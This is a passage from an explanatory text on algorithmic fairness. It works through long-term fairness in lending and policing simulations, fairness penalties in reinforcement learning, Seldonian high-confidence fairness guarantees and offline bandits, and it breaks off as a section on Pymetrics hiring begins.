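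The case for parity is also stronger when there is reason to think that the scores underestimate a group's creditworthiness. A lender using those scores approves fewer people in the group than is in its own interest, and a constraint that raises the group's selection rate partly corrects the mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't compare groups. The lender maximises the mean score change in the disadvantaged group while limiting how much profit it gives up. In the example with 900 people in group A, the unconstrained lender earns 370. Approving 40% of group B instead of 20% costs it 10 and produces the largest possible gain in scores. Parity would cost it 80 and harm group B. The alternative seems clearly better, but it requires the lender to know how loans affect scores, whereas the lender can enforce parity by counting approvals.

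### Lending as a Markov decision process

The one-step model ends before the borrowers come back for another loan. A Markov decision process describes repeated decisions with four components:

- States: what the lender can observe, such as an applicant's score and group.
- Actions: approve or refuse.
- Rewards: here, a profit of 1 for a repaid loan, a loss of 4 for a default and 0 for a refusal.
- Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. An applicant with a score of 600 and a 70% chance of repaying moves to 675 with probability 0.7 and to 450 with probability 0.3 if the lender approves the loan, and stays at 600 otherwise.

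"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant from the past. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A lender that looks ahead may make different decisions. A loan to the applicant with a score of 600 loses 0.5 on average. But suppose that people with a score of 675 repay 90% of the time, so that each later loan to them earns 0.5 on average. The first loan has a 70% chance of producing such a customer, so if the score doesn't change again, it adds an expected 0.35 per later round. After two later rounds, the expected gain is 0.7, which exceeds the initial loss.

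D'Amour and colleagues (2020) built a simulator for studying lending over many rounds. As Srinivasan (2020) describes it in *ML-fairness-gym*, a simulated bank sees each applicant's score and group and approves or refuses the loan. If the loan is approved, the simulator randomly determines whether the applicant repays, based on their probability of repaying, and then adjusts their score. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the software also simulates college admissions, the monitoring of sites for incidents and vaccine allocation.

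Over 100 steps, a bank that had to satisfy equal opportunity sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. That group's average credit score fell further behind than under the profit-maximising bank, but the group also received many more loans. Liu and colleagues had judged policies only by credit scores, and by that standard equal opportunity did harm here. Someone who values access to credit in itself could conclude from the same run that it helped.

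The long runs also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and violate it overall. Here is an example with two years:

| | Group A: repayers approved | Group B: repayers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The bank treated the groups equally in each year, but most of group B's good applicants came in the year when it was cautious. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data does not hold when the parts are combined.

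### A feedback loop in policing

Lending decisions change the borrowers, whereas predictive policing decisions can distort the data even if nobody's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues mention that Ensign and colleagues modelled this distortion with an urn, from which one draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day they send a patrol to one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the records, and the patrol records one incident. The first district's expected share of the records stays at 60% however long this continues, so collecting more records does not correct the initial error. If patrols are even slightly more likely to find an incident in the first district, its share of the patrols tends towards 100%.

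Incidents discovered without a patrol can weaken the feedback loop. In the policing simulations of *FairSense* (2025), the discovery rate for incidents outside the supposed hot spots was important for long-term fairness.

### Three definitions of long-term fairness

Researchers who use reinforcement learning need a definition of fairness that applies to a whole sequence of decisions. One option is to limit the gap between groups' returns. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the lender's return subject to

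|J_A − J_B| ≤ ε

where J_A and J_B are the expected returns of people in groups A and B. The borrowers' reward may differ from the lender's. For example, the lender may count profit while a borrower counts loans received. Satija and colleagues want the limit to hold even while the policy is still learning, a problem that the next section takes up, and for this they need a fair policy to start from.

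A designer can also compare ratios of accumulated benefits. In the table above, the benefit is a loan to someone who would repay it, and the ratio is the total number of such loans so far divided by the total number of applicants who would have repaid. The ratios after two years are 80% and 60%, a gap that a yearly check misses.

A third option is to compare the groups' later qualifications, such as their credit scores after several rounds. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats long-term fairness this way, as a requirement on states rather than rewards. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) imposes a similar requirement on an ordinary classifier, whose predictions must have acceptable effects later.

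The definitions can disagree. The parity lender in the earlier example gives both groups loans at the same rate, so there is no gap in returns if the borrowers' reward is the number of loans. But group B's scores fall while group A's rise. This lender would violate a limit on the gap in later scores, but a lender could meet that limit by holding down group A's scores. Satija and colleagues acknowledge the same risk of levelling down in their method.

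### A learning algorithm with a fairness penalty

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how much each group's qualifications improve under a policy. They add up each person's gains over time, such as changes in credit score, and define C as the average total gain in the advantaged group minus that in the disadvantaged group. The policy is fair in the long term if C is zero.

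Their algorithm is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. For lending, it works as follows:

1. The lender runs its current policy and records each applicant's state, group, decision, profit and change in qualification.
2. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each decision, which is how much more profit it leads to, now and later, than the policy's average decision in that state. It also estimates the total future gain in qualification after each decision.
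3. It considers a slightly different policy and calculates a weight for every recorded decision, which is the decision's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A decision that becomes 20% more likely has a weight of 1.2.
4. It uses the weighted records to estimate the new policy's average advantage and its gap C, without having to run the new policy.
5. It changes the policy in the direction that increases the objective below, and then collects new data.

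J = (average weighted advantage) − β₁ × (distance from the old policy) − β₂ × C²

The distance term keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the old records provide little evidence about a very different policy. The designer chooses β₁ and β₂.

Suppose the current policy approves half the applicants in each group. In group A, an approval yields a total future gain of 50 points and a refusal yields 10, so the average is 30. In group B, the figures are 30 and 0, so the average is 15. The gap is C = 15, and with β₂ = 0.01 the penalty is 2.25. If the lender approved 60% of group B, the weights there would be 1.2 for approvals and 0.8 for refusals. The group's average would rise to 0.5 × 1.2 × 30 = 18, the gap would shrink to 12 and the penalty would fall to 1.44. Ignoring the distance term, the algorithm makes this change if it reduces the advantage term by less than 0.81.

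The lender could instead approve only 40% of group A, which would reduce that group's average gain to 26, the gap to 11 and the penalty to 1.21. The formula therefore favours levelling down over helping group B, unless the lost profit from group A outweighs the smaller penalty. A designer who uses such a penalty should check each group's gains separately as well as the gap.

*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) applies the penalty in two other ways. One version subtracts it from the reward whenever the gap exceeds a tolerance, which also affects the estimated value of every earlier state that tends to lead to such a gap. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage, so an update can make a profitable decision less likely if that decision conflicts with the constraint. In simulations of lending, disease control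 and monitoring sites for incidents, the paper compares both versions with constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep each update within a fixed limit.

A fixed penalty does not guarantee a small gap. The reductions method in the previous section raises the penalty for a violation until the gap is within its limit, but here β₂ stays fixed at the value the designer chose. If unfair lending is profitable enough, the algorithm will learn to lend unfairly despite the penalty.

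### Short-term and long-term fairness together

A policy may need to be fair both now and in the long run, and these aims can conflict. Lear and Zhang cite earlier work showing that a policy that does not directly use group membership may not be able to remove the effect of membership on later qualifications. If group B starts with lower scores and the lender ignores group membership, it will keep giving group B fewer of the loans that raise scores.

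Lear and Zhang divide a long-term gap into three parts by cause. The direct effect comes from the immediate consequences of the policy's decisions. The indirect effect arises because earlier decisions have moved people into different states. The remaining part, which they call spurious, is due only to the environment. They calculate these parts using an imaginary policy that never approves anyone. If group A's scores would rise faster than group B's even under that policy, the lender did not cause that part of the gap, although it may still be able to offset it.

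Lear and Zhang connect this division to benefit fairness, which roughly requires treating people equally if they would benefit equally from a decision. They conclude that benefit fairness need not conflict with long-term fairness. This makes it a more promising short-term requirement to combine with a long-term goal than ignoring group membership, but applying it requires estimating how much each applicant would benefit.

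Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, let people choose a trade-off between profit and fairness after training, instead of fixing the weight on fairness in advance. They extend the Markov decision process with a feedback signal, which may reveal later whether a decision was correct, and keep a history of individuals, groups and decisions. A fairness measure maps any stretch of this history to a number that is zero for exact fairness and negative otherwise. For equal opportunity, the lending table above would give 0 for each year and −0.2 for both years together, so the score depends on how much of the history is measured. The learner treats profit and each fairness measure as separate objectives and produces a range of policies with different trade-offs.

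Cimpean and colleagues tested this in simulations of hiring and credit card fraud detection. Group membership could change over time, for example when a customer made a purchase while visiting another continent. In several scenarios, the learned policies were fairer but performed slightly worse. Group fairness and individual fairness did not necessarily go together, so designers who care about both need to measure them separately.

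In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) leave a trained policy unchanged but multiply the probability of each action by a factor that depends on the action's estimated effect on welfare. Their welfare measure gives more weight to those who are worse off. With weights of two thirds for the worse-off group and one third for the other, returns of 2 and 10 have a welfare of 4.7, while returns of 5 and 6 have a welfare of 5.3, although their sum is smaller. Levelling down from 2 and 10 to 2 and 2 would close the gap but reduce welfare to 2, which gives this measure an advantage over penalties based only on the gap.

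### When the lender sees only the repayments of accepted applicants

Most of these methods assume that the learner eventually observes who would have repaid, but a real lender cannot observe this for the people it refuses. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that measuring fairness only among accepted applicants can be uninformative. The true positive rate in this group is always 100%, because the lender has accepted everyone in it, so equal opportunity appears to hold under any policy. A learner that has to equalise the share of people who would repay can also appear to meet this requirement by accepting applicants with similar repayment rates from each group, whatever happens to the people it refuses.

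Their remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions can hide a gap as well. For the share of each group that would repay, the relationship is

observed gap = true gap + (r_A e_A − r_B e_B)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average overestimate of repayment among those people. Suppose 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. The lender refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and its predictions are right on average for group A but 10 percentage points too high for group B. The observed gap is 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 14 points. A learner could shrink it further by refusing more people in group B, which would look like progress.

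The true gap stays below a given limit if the observed gap and the error term are each below half that limit. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the error from people whom earlier policies accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now refused. This works only if earlier policies accepted some people like those now refused, so the algorithm encourages exploration. In partly synthetic environments, the algorithm was about as fair and as profitable as a learner with access to everyone's true outcome.

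### The price of fairness over short and long horizons

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a lender gives up if the groups' mean scores after lending may differ by at most α. The price of fairness is

1 − (highest profit under the constraint) / (highest profit without it)

in the worst possible case. For a single round of lending, they proved that the price approaches 1 as α approaches zero, so the constraint can cost almost all the profit. This can happen even if the groups' score distributions are nearly identical. For example, if only a few applicants are profitable and all of them belong to group A, a lender that must keep the averages equal may have to refuse them.

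Over many rounds, fairness can cost the lender much less. Jabbari and Wang study lenders that invest in borrowers by lending to everyone whose score is expected to rise, even at an initial loss. In the example at the start of this section, these are the borrowers in group B with a 70% chance of repaying. As their scores rise, they become profitable to lend to, and because scores have a maximum, people who started lower can catch up.

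Jabbari and Wang simulated one million people over 100 rounds and averaged the results of five runs. They compared the investment policy with three others:

- a policy that maximises immediate profit
- a policy that maximises profit while keeping the expected gap in mean scores within 0.01
- a policy that forces the expected gap to zero in every round

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than any of the others.

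The theorems behind this need strong assumptions. One version requires that the borrowers in whom the lender invests almost never default, because an early default can push someone's score too low for them to get another loan. If group A's advantage is 10 points on a 100-point scale, these borrowers' default rate must be well below 10%, compared with 30% in the example. Another version lets each borrower take several loans before the score changes, which averages out bad luck, and the price then falls to zero with high probability. The simulation did not meet all the assumptions, but the price was still small.

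The investment policy does nothing for people whom a loan is expected to harm. In the example, they make up 60% of group B and 20% of group A. The theorems allow for this by permitting a gap large enough to cover their scores. Fairness therefore requires little sacrifice in the long run partly because the definition leaves out the people who are hardest to help.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reach a similar conclusion about the lender's interest. They ask whether, among policies that look like reasonable compromises between profit and fairness before use, a fairer one would have been better for both sides afterwards. Lending to a borrower at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the loan also leaves that borrower better off than a refusal would, the lender gains later from having been slightly more generous. In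 the example, the break-even borrower repays with probability 80% and can expect to gain 30 points.

This argument is simplest when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, because then no group's acceptance rate falls. If fairness means closing the gap, the lender may also accept fewer people from the advantaged group, and its later gains from the disadvantaged group must outweigh that loss. On US credit scores, policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than fairer ones when the lender bore costs only on the loans it made.

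Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can gain from harm to its borrowers. A lender that aims to predict accurately may benefit when people's prospects get worse, because someone who almost always defaults is easier to predict than someone who repays half the time. Higher accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

### Whether changing base rates resolves the conflict between criteria

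The impossibility theorems in the section on COMPAS no longer apply if lending makes the groups' base rates equal. The lender in the first section had equal error rates in both groups, but 80% of its approved borrowers repaid in group A and 50% in group B. In the following table, its error rates stay fixed while group B's base rate rises.

| Base rate in group B | Share of approved borrowers in group B who repay |
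|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 35% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% |

Once the other group's base rate reaches group A's 50%, equal error rates and equal predictive values both hold. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) showed that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility between common fairness criteria.

When it is possible, making the groups' base rates converge resolves the conflict between fairness criteria better than choosing one criterion. But the lender still faces the conflict until the rates converge, which could take years. The rates can also converge because group A's prospects get worse. The approach also requires a policy that can influence the outcome. A loan can plausibly improve someone's finances, whereas a court that only decides whom to detain has fewer ways to lower reoffending.

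Equal base rates may not last, either. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) simulates two groups in a society where college places are scarce and give a high chance of moving up. When neither group had an advantage, chance repeatedly created temporary gaps between them, but they were equal on average in the long run. A very small advantage from one group's social network made the gap permanent. If the model is right, a policy that has reached parity still needs monitoring.

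### What simulations can establish

One simulated example is enough to refute the claim that parity always benefits the disadvantaged group. Simulations can also show how such a failure happens and which quantities it depends on. But a particular lender cannot use them to determine whether parity would harm its own applicants, because they rely on the modeller's assumptions about how borrowers respond.

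In the first example in this section, the ranking of the policies depends on that assumption. If a default lowers a score by 75 points instead of 150 and nothing else changes, parity still leads the lender to approve 80% of group B when group A has 900 people. But group B's mean score now rises by 15 points, compared with 12 without the constraint. Halving this penalty changes parity from the worst policy for group B to a better one than unconstrained lending. Liu and colleagues took the repayment rates in their simulation from data, but they chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points.

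Most of these simulations assume that people keep applying, which can also make their results misleading. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* lets applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to others. Without a fairness constraint, lending in that simulation appeared to become fairer, but only because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out of the data.

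*FairSense* takes its parameters from published studies where possible, and states that its results are only as valid as its model of the environment. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) propose drawing the assumptions as a causal diagram. The diagram can be the basis for a simulation if the modeller knows how the environment responds. Otherwise, it can show how to estimate a new policy's effects from data collected under an old one.

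Such estimates are hardest to make for applicants far below the lender's threshold, and in the example the harm from parity comes from lending to them. A lender can compare the later scores of applicants just above and just below its threshold, who are much alike except that only some of them got a loan. It has no such comparison for applicants far below the threshold.

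## Grade prediction with a statistical guarantee of fairness

With a fixed fairness penalty, like those in the previous section, a designer does not know how likely a policy is to treat new people unfairly. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that return a model only if the data show with high confidence that it meets a constraint, and otherwise report that they found no solution. The researchers call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and tested one by using it to predict university grades.

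### Predicting grades from entrance exams

The data cover 43,303 students in Brazil and include each student's sex, nine entrance exam scores, and average grade over the first three semesters on a scale from 0 to 4. The measure of unfairness is the average prediction error for women minus the average for men, where the error is the predicted grade minus the actual one. This measure is close to Anne Cleary's 1968 definition of test bias, which the section on COMPAS described.

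Thomas and colleagues asked for a gap of at most 0.05 grade points in either direction, with a failure probability of 5%.

| Method | Gap (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a small fairness penalty | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty ten times as large | −0.04 |
| Seldonian linear regression | +0.03 |

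Ordinary regression predicted women's grades 0.28 points too low relative to men's. A university that admitted students by predicted grade would therefore reject some women who would have done better than men it accepted. The Seldonian version removed most of the gap, but its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. The larger penalty also worked fairly well on average, but a designer would not have known in advance which penalty to choose.

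None of these models uses the student's sex to make a prediction. The constrained model closes the gap by weighting the exams differently. Suppose there were only two exams, and women scored 0.5 points lower than men in mathematics and 0.3 points higher in languages, but got university grades 0.20 points higher. A model that gives each exam a weight of 0.4 predicts that women will do 0.08 points worse than men, so the gap between the predicted and actual differences is −0.28. With weights of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.7 for languages, it predicts that women will do 0.16 points better, and the gap shrinks to −0.04. As with the reductions method, the model may give a feature more weight partly because it indicates group membership.

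### How the algorithm works

Let D be the training data and a(D) the model that algorithm a returns. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a model is unfair. For the grades, g is the absolute gap minus 0.05. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability that the user tolerates. The regression algorithm works as follows:

1. The user chooses g and δ. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own introduction to the method, gives the example of typing a formula that limits the difference between men's and women's false negative rates to 0.1.
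2. The algorithm puts 20% of the data in one set and 80% in another.
3. It uses the smaller set to find the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test in the next step.
4. It uses the larger set to calculate an upper bound on that model's unfairness. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.
5. If the bound is within the user's limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

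The test needs separate data because a model may look fair on the first set only by luck.

### What 1,000 people per group can certify

One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. If Z₁ to Z_m are independent values from the same distribution and lie in a range of width b, then with probability at least 1 − δ their true mean is at most

(average of the Z values) + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

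Suppose the test data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the constraint concerns their selection rates. The algorithm pairs each woman with a man and subtracts his decision from hers, counting selection as 1 and rejection as 0. The result is −1, 0 or 1, so b = 2. Because the gap could go in either direction, each direction gets half of the 5% failure probability, and the margin is

2 × √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.086

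Even if the model selected the same share of women and men in the test data, the algorithm could certify only that the true gap is at most 8.6 percentage points. With a limit of 10 points, the measured gap would have to be 1.4 points or less for the model to pass.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it uses only the range of possible values. Student's t-test uses how much the observed values vary and assumes that their average is approximately normally distributed. The table compares the two margins when about half of each group is selected.

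| People in each group | Hoeffding margin (percentage points) | t-test margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With this pairing, the smaller group determines the margin, so 100 women and 10,000 men give the result in the first row. Equal opportunity needs more data because it counts only people with the positive outcome. If 20% of a group of 1,000 would repay a loan, the algorithm can use only 200 people, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 19 points. The algorithm may therefore certify no model for a small minority unless the user accepts a very loose limit.

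Hoeffding's inequality is even less practical for grades. Prediction errors can lie between −4 and 4, so the difference between two errors has a range of 16. With that range, 1,000 pairs give a margin of 0.69 grade points. Even if the Brazilian data contained equal numbers of women and men, the 80% reserved for testing would give a margin of 0.17, more than three times the limit.

The grade experiment therefore used the t-test. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of one grade point, the t-test's margin on the same data would be about 0.015. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation like the t-test's. The approximation is probably good for averages of thousands of grades, but it can fail badly for rare events. If a rare mistake does not appear in the test data, the measured variation is zero, so the t-test's margin is also zero.

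### Results as the sample grows

In the grade experiment, the researchers trained 43,303 models, each on all but one of the students, and the algorithm always found a solution. This is weak evidence about the failure probability, because the training sets were almost identical. Two other experiments tested the failure probability better.

In a simulated hiring problem, the algorithm predicted applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the limit, and the t-test version did so less than 5% of the time.

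The researchers also used the Brazilian data to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, with 250 trials at each sample size. They imposed five fairness criteria in turn, including statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The Seldonian algorithms violated the constraints in fewer than 5% of trials at every sample size. Fairlearn's reductions method and another fairness method each violated at least one constraint, and often returned unfair models when trained on small samples. The Seldonian algorithms often found no solution or returned a less accurate model when they had little data, but were about as accurate as the best alternatives when they had enough.

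The comparison favours the Seldonian algorithms somewhat. Finding no solution counts as obeying the constraint, so an algorithm that never returned a solution would never be counted as violating it. The available code for Fairlearn supported only two of the five criteria, and the researchers substituted equalized odds for the other three. The limits were also loose, at 15 percentage points for selection rates, 20 for true positive rates and 35 for equalized odds.

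### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% failure probability is defined over possible training samples, not over applicants or the models that users receive. Suppose 100 universities each run the algorithm on their own data, and every model it proposes is slightly too unfair. The test rejects about 95 of them, and about five pass by chance. Every model in use is then unfair, even though the guarantee holds. This matters less when the algorithm nearly always returns a model, because the failure rate among returned models is then close to the overall rate.

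A designer can also undermine the guarantee by trying again after a refusal. If 20 unfair models each have a 5% chance of passing on fresh test data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm for sequential decisions avoids this problem by dividing the permitted failure probability among all the candidates it tests.

A refusal is most useful when the institution already has an acceptable way to decide. If a university's current admissions process discriminates, "No Solution Found" leaves that process in place. A refusal can also indicate that the user's fairness requirements conflict. If two groups' actual grades differ, a user who demands both equal average predictions and equal average errors should normally get no solution.

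The guarantee covers only the measure that the user chose. For example, a model could predict grades 0.3 points too low for the strongest half of women and 0.3 points too high for the rest, and still have an average error of zero for women. A NeurIPS reviewer made a similar objection to a later algorithm of this kind, arguing that it ensures certain statistical properties and that calling its solutions "fair" is problematic. The guarantee also relies on the recorded grades being accurate, so it does not protect against bias in how lecturers mark.

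Sometimes an organisation wants to share transformed data for others to train their own models on. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the guarantee to this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in selection rates must stay below the limit for *every* model that could be built on the transformed data. This is a strong requirement, and there may be no useful algorithm that meets it when the limit, δ and the dataset are all very small.

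### When the population changes

Like the guarantee for the reductions method, this one assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the people in the data. The Brazilian data include grades only for admitted students, just as a lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so a guarantee based on those grades may not hold for everyone who applies.

The mix of applicants can also change over time. Suppose the average prediction error is zero for men, zero for women from private schools, and −0.10 for women from state schools. If 30% of the women come from state schools, the gap between women and men is −0.03, within the limit of 0.05. If the share rises to 60%, the gap becomes −0.06 and the model exceeds the limit. A change in the ratio of women to men would not affect the gap, because the measure averages errors within each sex.

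A designer who expects the state school share to stay below 60% could calculate separate bounds for the two groups of women and combine them in the worst permitted proportion. This gives a guarantee for any share up to 60%, but it requires enough data on each group. It also assumes that the model's average error within each group stays the same, and a new exam or curriculum could change that error.

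Thomas and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of principle and do not recommend using the resulting models as they are. The largely theoretical *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) also uses standard benchmark datasets. Such tests cannot show whether a constraint will hold in practice. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model (covered in a later section) met its constraint in testing but not in a live pilot.

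### Policies learned from logged decisions

A grade predictor learns from students whose grades are known, but a tutoring system that chooses between two lessons gets only the result of the lesson it chose. The tutoring system faces a contextual bandit problem, in which a policy observes some information about a person, takes one action and receives a reward for that action alone. In the offline version, a new policy learns from a log of an older policy's decisions.

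The usual way to evaluate the new policy is importance sampling. If the old policy gave a certain kind of student lesson A 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, each recorded result for those students in that lesson counts three times. This reweighting makes guarantees harder to obtain. If the new policy always chooses lesson A, a test score between 0 and 1 can become any number up to 5, so the Hoeffding margin may be five times as large, and restoring the original margin takes 25 times as much data. If the old policy never chose lesson A for these students, the data contain no results for them in that lesson to reweight.

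Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, developed the RobinHood algorithm for this setting. They proved that the probability that it returns an unfair policy is no higher than a limit set by the user. Users can define their own fairness measures. The algorithm calculates an interval for each quantity in the formula, then combines the intervals. For example, if the selection rate is between 40% and 50% for women and between 50% and 60% for men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is between 0.67 and 1. The midpoints give a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule in the next section, but the algorithm could not certify the policy because the ratio could be as low as 0.67.

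The researchers tested RobinHood in three settings:

- a tutoring system, with a user study and several fairness definitions made for the purpose
- loan approval, with a German credit dataset
- predictions of reoffending, with ProPublica's COMPAS data

In each setting it found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms. The German dataset covers only 1,000 people, and about 240 remain for the fairness test after the other splits. If half of those 240 were women, the Hoeffding margin for approval rates would be about 25 percentage points even without reweighting. A lender with so little data would have to rely on approximate bounds or accept a loose limit.

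*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's search is hard to apply to large datasets with many features and that its results may be too conservative. It also gives a practical example of why a constraint may be necessary. When an algorithm learned which messages to send patients as reminders to pick up their prescriptions, optimising without a fairness constraint widened the gap in rewards between two groups.

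### Guarantees about later effects

For sequences of decisions, Thomas and colleagues compare a new policy with the current one. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, they required that a new policy not increase low blood sugar. Their algorithm never broke this constraint in 200 trials, while a comparable algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often did. A lender could similarly require that a new policy not lower either group's average credit score compared with the current policy. Unlike a limit on the gap between groups, this would prevent levelling down of those scores.

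*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* gives a statistical guarantee of fairness for a classifier. The algorithm estimates from historical data how predictions affect people, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed this. But it needs records of later outcomes, which a lender may have to wait years to collect.

Such effects can be hard to certify. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan changes a score by between −150 and +75 points, a range of 225. With 1,000 members of group B, a 5% failure probability and no reweighting, the Hoeffding margin is 8.7 points. A measured gain of 12 points, the best result for group B in the earlier example, would exceed this margin, so the lender could certify that the policy does no harm on average. It could not certify a policy with a measured gain of 0.75 points, even though that policy might well be harmless.

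### Fairness while a policy is still learning

All these algorithms learn from existing records. A policy that learns while in use can treat people unfairly before it has learned enough, and those people do not benefit from its later improvement. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed that a learner may choose one applicant with a higher probability than another only if the first has a higher expected reward, such as a better chance of repaying a loan. This rule must hold throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ.

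A policy that already knows the expected rewards can follow this rule at no cost, since it would choose the best option anyway. A learner does not know them, so it has to treat options equally until it can tell them apart. Suppose a lender has estimated the repayment rates of four groups of applicants:

| Group | Interval for the repayment rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70–80% |
| 2 | 62–72% |
| 3 | 55–64% |
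| 4 | 30–40% |

Group 2 might be as good as group 1, and group 3 might be as good as group 2. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives the first three groups the same chance of a loan, even though group 1 is clearly better than group 3. Only group 4 can get a lower chance.

This caution slows learning. With k options, ordinary algorithms start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while any algorithm that follows the rule may need a number proportional to k³. When the learner also has information about each applicant, the slowdown depends on how that information relates to the reward. Learning remains feasible if the relationship is linear, but if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous defaults, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine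 Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) improved the result for linear relationships, achieving a learning rate close to that of the best unconstrained algorithms, though necessarily worse.

In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) extended the rule to Markov decision processes, where it compares the long-term rewards of actions. They proved that following it exactly can take time exponential in the number of states. Their example is a chain of states in which moving right leads one step further and moving left leads back to the start. Every state has a reward of 0.5 except the last, whose reward may be 0.5 or 1. Until the learner reaches the end, it cannot know whether moving right is better, so it must choose each direction half the time. If the end is 20 steps away, reaching it takes about 2.1 million moves on average, while an unconstrained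 learner could reach it in 20.

Learning still takes exponential time even if slightly unequal probabilities are allowed. A different relaxation lets the learner favour a worse action as long as its long-term reward is not *much* worse. A large reward at the end of a long chain is then less of an obstacle, because discounting makes distant rewards nearly irrelevant to the current choice. Jabbari and colleagues found an algorithm for this version that runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

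The time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later reward. They proved this is unavoidable. With two actions, the relevant term in their bound is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. So the relaxed rule is practical mainly when distant rewards count for little, although these are worst-case results and many real problems may be easier.

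The rule is also weak in that it forbids favouring a worse option but does not require favouring a better one. A firm could therefore prefer group A whenever its applicants are better and choose at random whenever group B's are. A lender that decided every application by coin flip would also satisfy the rule, although many of its borrowers would default. Satija and colleagues' approach in the previous section avoids initial random treatment by starting with a policy already known to be fair, but a lender entering a new market may not have one.

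## Pymetrics and job screening under the four-fifths rule

The Seldonian algorithms in the previous section return a model only if it passes a fairness test on data not used in training. Pymetrics, a US company that screened job applicants for large employers, used a simpler test of this kind, rejecting any model whose selection rates differed too much between groups. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues confirmed in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the company ran the test as it said. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later obtained the company's records and found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that about a tenth of the positions they could test failed the same standard for Black applicants.

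The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The rule is a loose form of statistical parity, so an employer can check it without knowing who would have done the job well. It is also rather crude. A test that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, even though it rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first.

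### One model for each job

Pymetrics built its models in five steps, which Wilson and colleagues describe:

1. The employer chose 50 to 100 of its best employees in the job. They played twelve online games, based on psychology experiments, that are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks.
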